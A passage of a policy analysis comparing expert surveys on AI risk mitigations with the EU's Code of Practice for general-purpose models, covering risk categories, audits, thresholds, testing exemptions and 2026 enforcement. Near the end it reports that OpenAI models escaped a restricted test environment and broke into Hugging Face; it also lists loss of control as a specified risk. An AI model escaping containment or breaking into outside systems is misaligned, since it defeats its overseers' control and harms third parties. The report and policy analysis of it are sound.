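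The match is encouraging, but the studies are not independent. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both, and the 2023 survey is a listed source for 15 of Uuk's 27 measures. The 2023 respondents also judged what companies should do, while the 2024 respondents judged what would reduce particular risks. That may be why nobody in 2023 objected to screening customers' identities, but only 40% in 2024 agreed that it would reduce bias.

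Uuk and colleagues reached few people from industry. They suggest that academics and non-profit staff may be more worried about AI than people in companies, which would push the ratings up. But in the 2023 survey, the 25 respondents who worked at AI companies agreed with the practices more than the academics did, so industry staff are not necessarily harder to convince, at least in principle.

Two reviewers assessed the 2023 paper for the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. One of the main reservations came from a reviewer, quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, who thought the questions captured agreement in principle but not the trade-offs of real governance. The other reviewer was concerned that the list included practices taken from the companies whose staff were then asked to approve them. The first objection applies equally to Uuk's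 survey, but the second applies less because so few of its respondents worked in industry.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey than Uuk's, examined one of the eight measures more closely. In autumn 2024, 166 of 379 invited experts answered questions about the thresholds at which a model should trigger extra precautions. They generally agreed that companies should not set these thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should disclose when a model crosses one. This fits the support for outside scrutiny and reporting in Uuk's survey. But Schuett and Choi's respondents did not agree on what else a company should do after a breach, whereas Uuk's measure requires an immediate halt. The 51% to 78% agreement with that measure may therefore hide disagreement about the halt, its most important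 part.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers in rounds and can revise its views. These experts considered whole packages of measures, and they also expected mitigation to help considerably. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the number fell to five.

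One of the remaining five, weapons and cyberattacks, overlaps with the areas where Uuk's respondents were most confident that measures would work. The two findings are compatible, because a measure can reduce a risk substantially and still leave it too high. Three of the others (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power) are outside the four areas Uuk and colleagues asked about.

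The available measures are now easier to survey. The MIT AI Risk Initiative released *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a draft database and classification of measures drawn from 13 documents, and a paper on the taxonomy followed in December 2025. The database organises measures and gives future researchers a broader starting point than one team's reading, but a measure's inclusion is not evidence that it works.

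Evidence that these measures work is still scarce. The surveys and the Delphi study all record opinion, and it is hard to find anything from 2025 or 2026 that shows an audit, an incident report or a whistleblower policy reducing a large-scale harm. Uuk and colleagues note that companies had already promised several of the measures, and that OpenAI had let outsiders test its o1 model before release, but this only shows that companies were adopting them. Filtering is the easiest of the eight to test, because researchers can attack a filter repeatedly and count how often they get through. Incident reporting is harder to test, because a researcher would need to know how many accidents would have happened without the reports. The best support the respondents offered for it was the comparison with aviation.

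## How do the two studies compare with the EU's Code of Practice?

The Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, written by independent experts, is the part that deals with systemic risk. It covers most of the measures that the surveyed experts favoured, though some only in a weaker form. The chapter differs more from the studies on risks, because it names only four that every provider must assess.

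### Did the papers influence the Code?

Both papers were aimed at the Code of Practice. In the survey paper, Uuk and colleagues describe the AI Office as the AI Act's main enforcer and argue that research on effective measures should inform its codes. According to Khutsishvili's *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (2025), drafting began in October 2024, after an opening plenary in September. The first draft appeared on 14 November, the date on the survey paper, and the taxonomy paper followed eight days later. Neither finished paper could have shaped the first draft, but the drafters still had to write the second (December 2024), third (March 2025) and final versions.

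Some people involved in the studies also worked on the Code. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) disclosed that the Future of Life Institute took part in the drafting as a stakeholder. Uuk's co-author Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the working group on transparency and copyright, which did not write the systemic-risk rules. Two others had roles closer to those rules. Marta Ziosi, a named respondent to the survey, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, and Markus Anderljung, who is thanked in the paper for reviewing it, was a vice-chair of the group on internal governance.

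So at least two leading drafters knew about the survey, but that doesn't show they used it. The final chapter has no reference list, and the only outside study it names is a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Similar content is also weak evidence, because the drafters could have found the same measures in the sources Uuk's team used.

### Thirteen categories and four specified risks

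The Code begins with five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then singles out four "specified" risks:

- help with CBRN attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

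Providers that sign the Code must treat these four risks as systemic. For each one, they define measurable levels of capability, called tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They also list other possible risks, check them against the Act's definition and decide for themselves which are systemic. A provider that concludes discrimination is not systemic has no duty under the Code to analyse it further, although it must describe to the AI Office how it identified its risks.

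Two of the taxonomy's 13 categories, control and warfare, closely match risks specified in the Code. The Code's cyber offence risk covers part of the security category, and its harmful manipulation risk covers part of democracy and information. Discrimination, the environment, economic security, non-human welfare and concentration of power appear in the Code only as examples for providers to draw on when listing risks. The Code does not include governance failure as a risk, and it treats irreversibility as a characteristic that any risk might have.

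Three of those examples (the environment, non-human welfare and concentration of power) are in the taxonomy but not in Recital 110. Any of the nearly 1,000 participants could have suggested them, so the overlap doesn't show that the taxonomy influenced the Code.

The Code also lists 37 sources of risk, compared with 50 in the taxonomy. Of the Code's sources, 14 are capabilities, 10 are tendencies such as power-seeking or discriminatory bias, and 13 concern a model's circumstances, such as its access to tools or its number of users. The Code omits races between companies and winner-take-all markets, both of which the taxonomy includes. This is understandable because the Code is addressed to individual providers, and no single company can change the market it competes in.

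Uuk and colleagues also concluded that systemic risks usually build up gradually. The Code's list of characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic includes high speed and chain reactions, but not gradual buildup.

### Were fundamental rights sidelined?

The first draft of the Code listed large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and loss of control, but the final text makes it one of the optional examples. The objection to this change is that providers have little reason to volunteer for extra work, so they may mention risks to fundamental rights briefly in a report without any real analysis. The Code does give a provider 15 days to report a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations that its model's involvement led to, but only after the harm has occurred and someone has noticed it.

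The chairs and vice-chairs defended a narrow focus in a statement published with the chapter. They consider the core of the legal definition to be its requirement that a risk be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They had drafted the chapter assuming that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. On this view, other laws should address discrimination that a much weaker model could produce.

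This reading of the Act is hard to fault, but as policy it depends on the other laws working, and one of them has been delayed. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring programs, to 2 December 2027, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The Digital Services Act fills part of the gap, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarised an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface. Böswald considers the Digital Services Act the main framework for addressing ChatGPT's risks to fundamental rights and elections, but points out that it does not regulate how companies build or train models.

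The survey's risks also differ from the Code's four. The survey covered bias, which is optional under the Code, but not loss of control, which every signatory has to assess.

### The eight measures in the Code

The match is closer for measures, although the details matter.

| Measure in the survey | Nearest provision in the Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party pre-deployment audits | Qualified outside evaluators test the model (Appendix 3.5) | Two exceptions allow a provider to go without them |
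| Incident reporting and security information sharing | Providers send the AI Office a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Commitment 9) | A near miss does not trigger a report by itself |
| Whistleblower protections | Non-retaliation and yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy are signs of a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3) | These are examples, and there is no mention of non-disparagement agreements |
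| Pre-deployment risk assessments | Providers complete a full assessment before release and repeat it after major changes (Measure 1.2) | Very close, but the provider decides which risks to add to the four |
| Risk-focused governance | A board-level committee oversees risk, a separate executive monitors it and internal auditors check the process (Measure 8.1) | Close, but providers may choose another structure |
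| Intolerable risk thresholds | Providers proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable (Measures 4.1 and 4.2) | The provider sets the threshold, not a third party |
| External assessment of testing | Providers give the AI Office their test methods, results and sample outputs (Measure 7.3) | No outside firm has to check how the company runs its tests |
| Input and output filtering | Filtering is one example of a suitable safeguard (Measure 5.1) | Providers may use other safeguards |

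The difference over thresholds is probably the most important. Under the Code, the company writes its own criteria, adds a safety margin and applies them to its own model, so respondents' support for third-party red lines doesn't necessarily extend to the Code's thresholds. Thresholds were among the five highest-rated measures in the preliminary survey of June 2024, when the description didn't yet mention a third party, but one participant commented that they would be "Effective if identified by legitimate 3rd parties".

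Martino Lena made a related criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (November 2026). She argued that the AI Office is enforcing the law using definitions that providers still partly set, and that providers are not required to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. This is less true of companies that sign the Code, because they have to justify their criteria to the AI Office and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Even so, two companies can set different risk tiers for the same danger, and the AI Office has no common standard for comparing them.

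The exceptions to outside testing could also matter a good deal. One covers models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which roughly means that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and the provider sees no materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model can have been released before the Code existed, provided that the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model may therefore never have gone through the Code's own assessment. The other exception applies when a provider searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The provider must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty. Providers may well need this exception if qualified evaluators are scarce.

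The Code goes beyond the eight recommendations in one respect, by requiring providers to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. Respondents rated a similar measure, deeper access for researchers, highest against bias. But the Code's access relates to risks the provider has identified as systemic, so it may be of little use to someone studying bias.

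In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the Code's governance provisions. It includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

More fundamentally, the survey's respondents assumed the measures would be legally required, whereas the Code is voluntary. Article 55 binds all providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, but a company that doesn't sign the Code can propose another way of meeting its duties. Article 55 requires evaluation, for instance, but doesn't explicitly require an outsider to do it. The respondents were therefore rating measures under a stricter regime than the one the EU has.

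### Uuk's case against delay

By July 2025, the main dispute was over whether the rules should start on time. On 30 June, 33 European start-up founders and investors called the Code "incomplete" and complained that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form. Three days later, the chief executives of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

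Caroli and Uuk replied on 10 July, hours before the Commission published the Code. They pointed out that the binding duties were in the Act, which companies had been able to read for a year, and that the Code only helped companies meet them. Only a handful of companies would face the strictest rules, and many of those had already published safety frameworks. They argued that a delay would penalise the companies that had prepared in good faith.

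They also thought the Code had already been "substantially weakened". The drafters had held workshops for model providers alone, with no equivalent for civil society groups.

These two arguments are in tension. If the rules "reflect what many companies already do", as Caroli and Uuk wrote, complying should cost those companies little, but the Code will also change their behavior less. It could still make their existing promises harder to abandon under competitive pressure.

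Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (DeepLearning.AI, *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*). Most of its competitors did sign. In July 2026 the Code had more than twenty signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

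In the same article, Uuk presented the Code as a way to update expectations without reopening the law. He accepted that critics could reasonably ask whether a voluntary document can be relied on so heavily, and thought the answer would depend on enforcement.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, order changes, have a model removed from the market and impose fines. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Council approved amendments to the Act in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), but they did not postpone these powers.

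Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which the Code's chairs had asked for because they considered existing legal protection inadequate. The channel partly makes up for the weak wording of Measure 8.3.

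The chairs had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit, but by late September it had about 40. The evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The survey assumes a competent regulator, and that assumption is still some way from being met, at least in staff numbers.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The New York Times reported, in an article that Uuk summarised, that enforcement was unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Code appears to cover more, since its signatories, including OpenAI, promise to report serious incidents across a model's whole lifecycle. A first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days. Yet Brando Benifei,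 who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to Gao. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.
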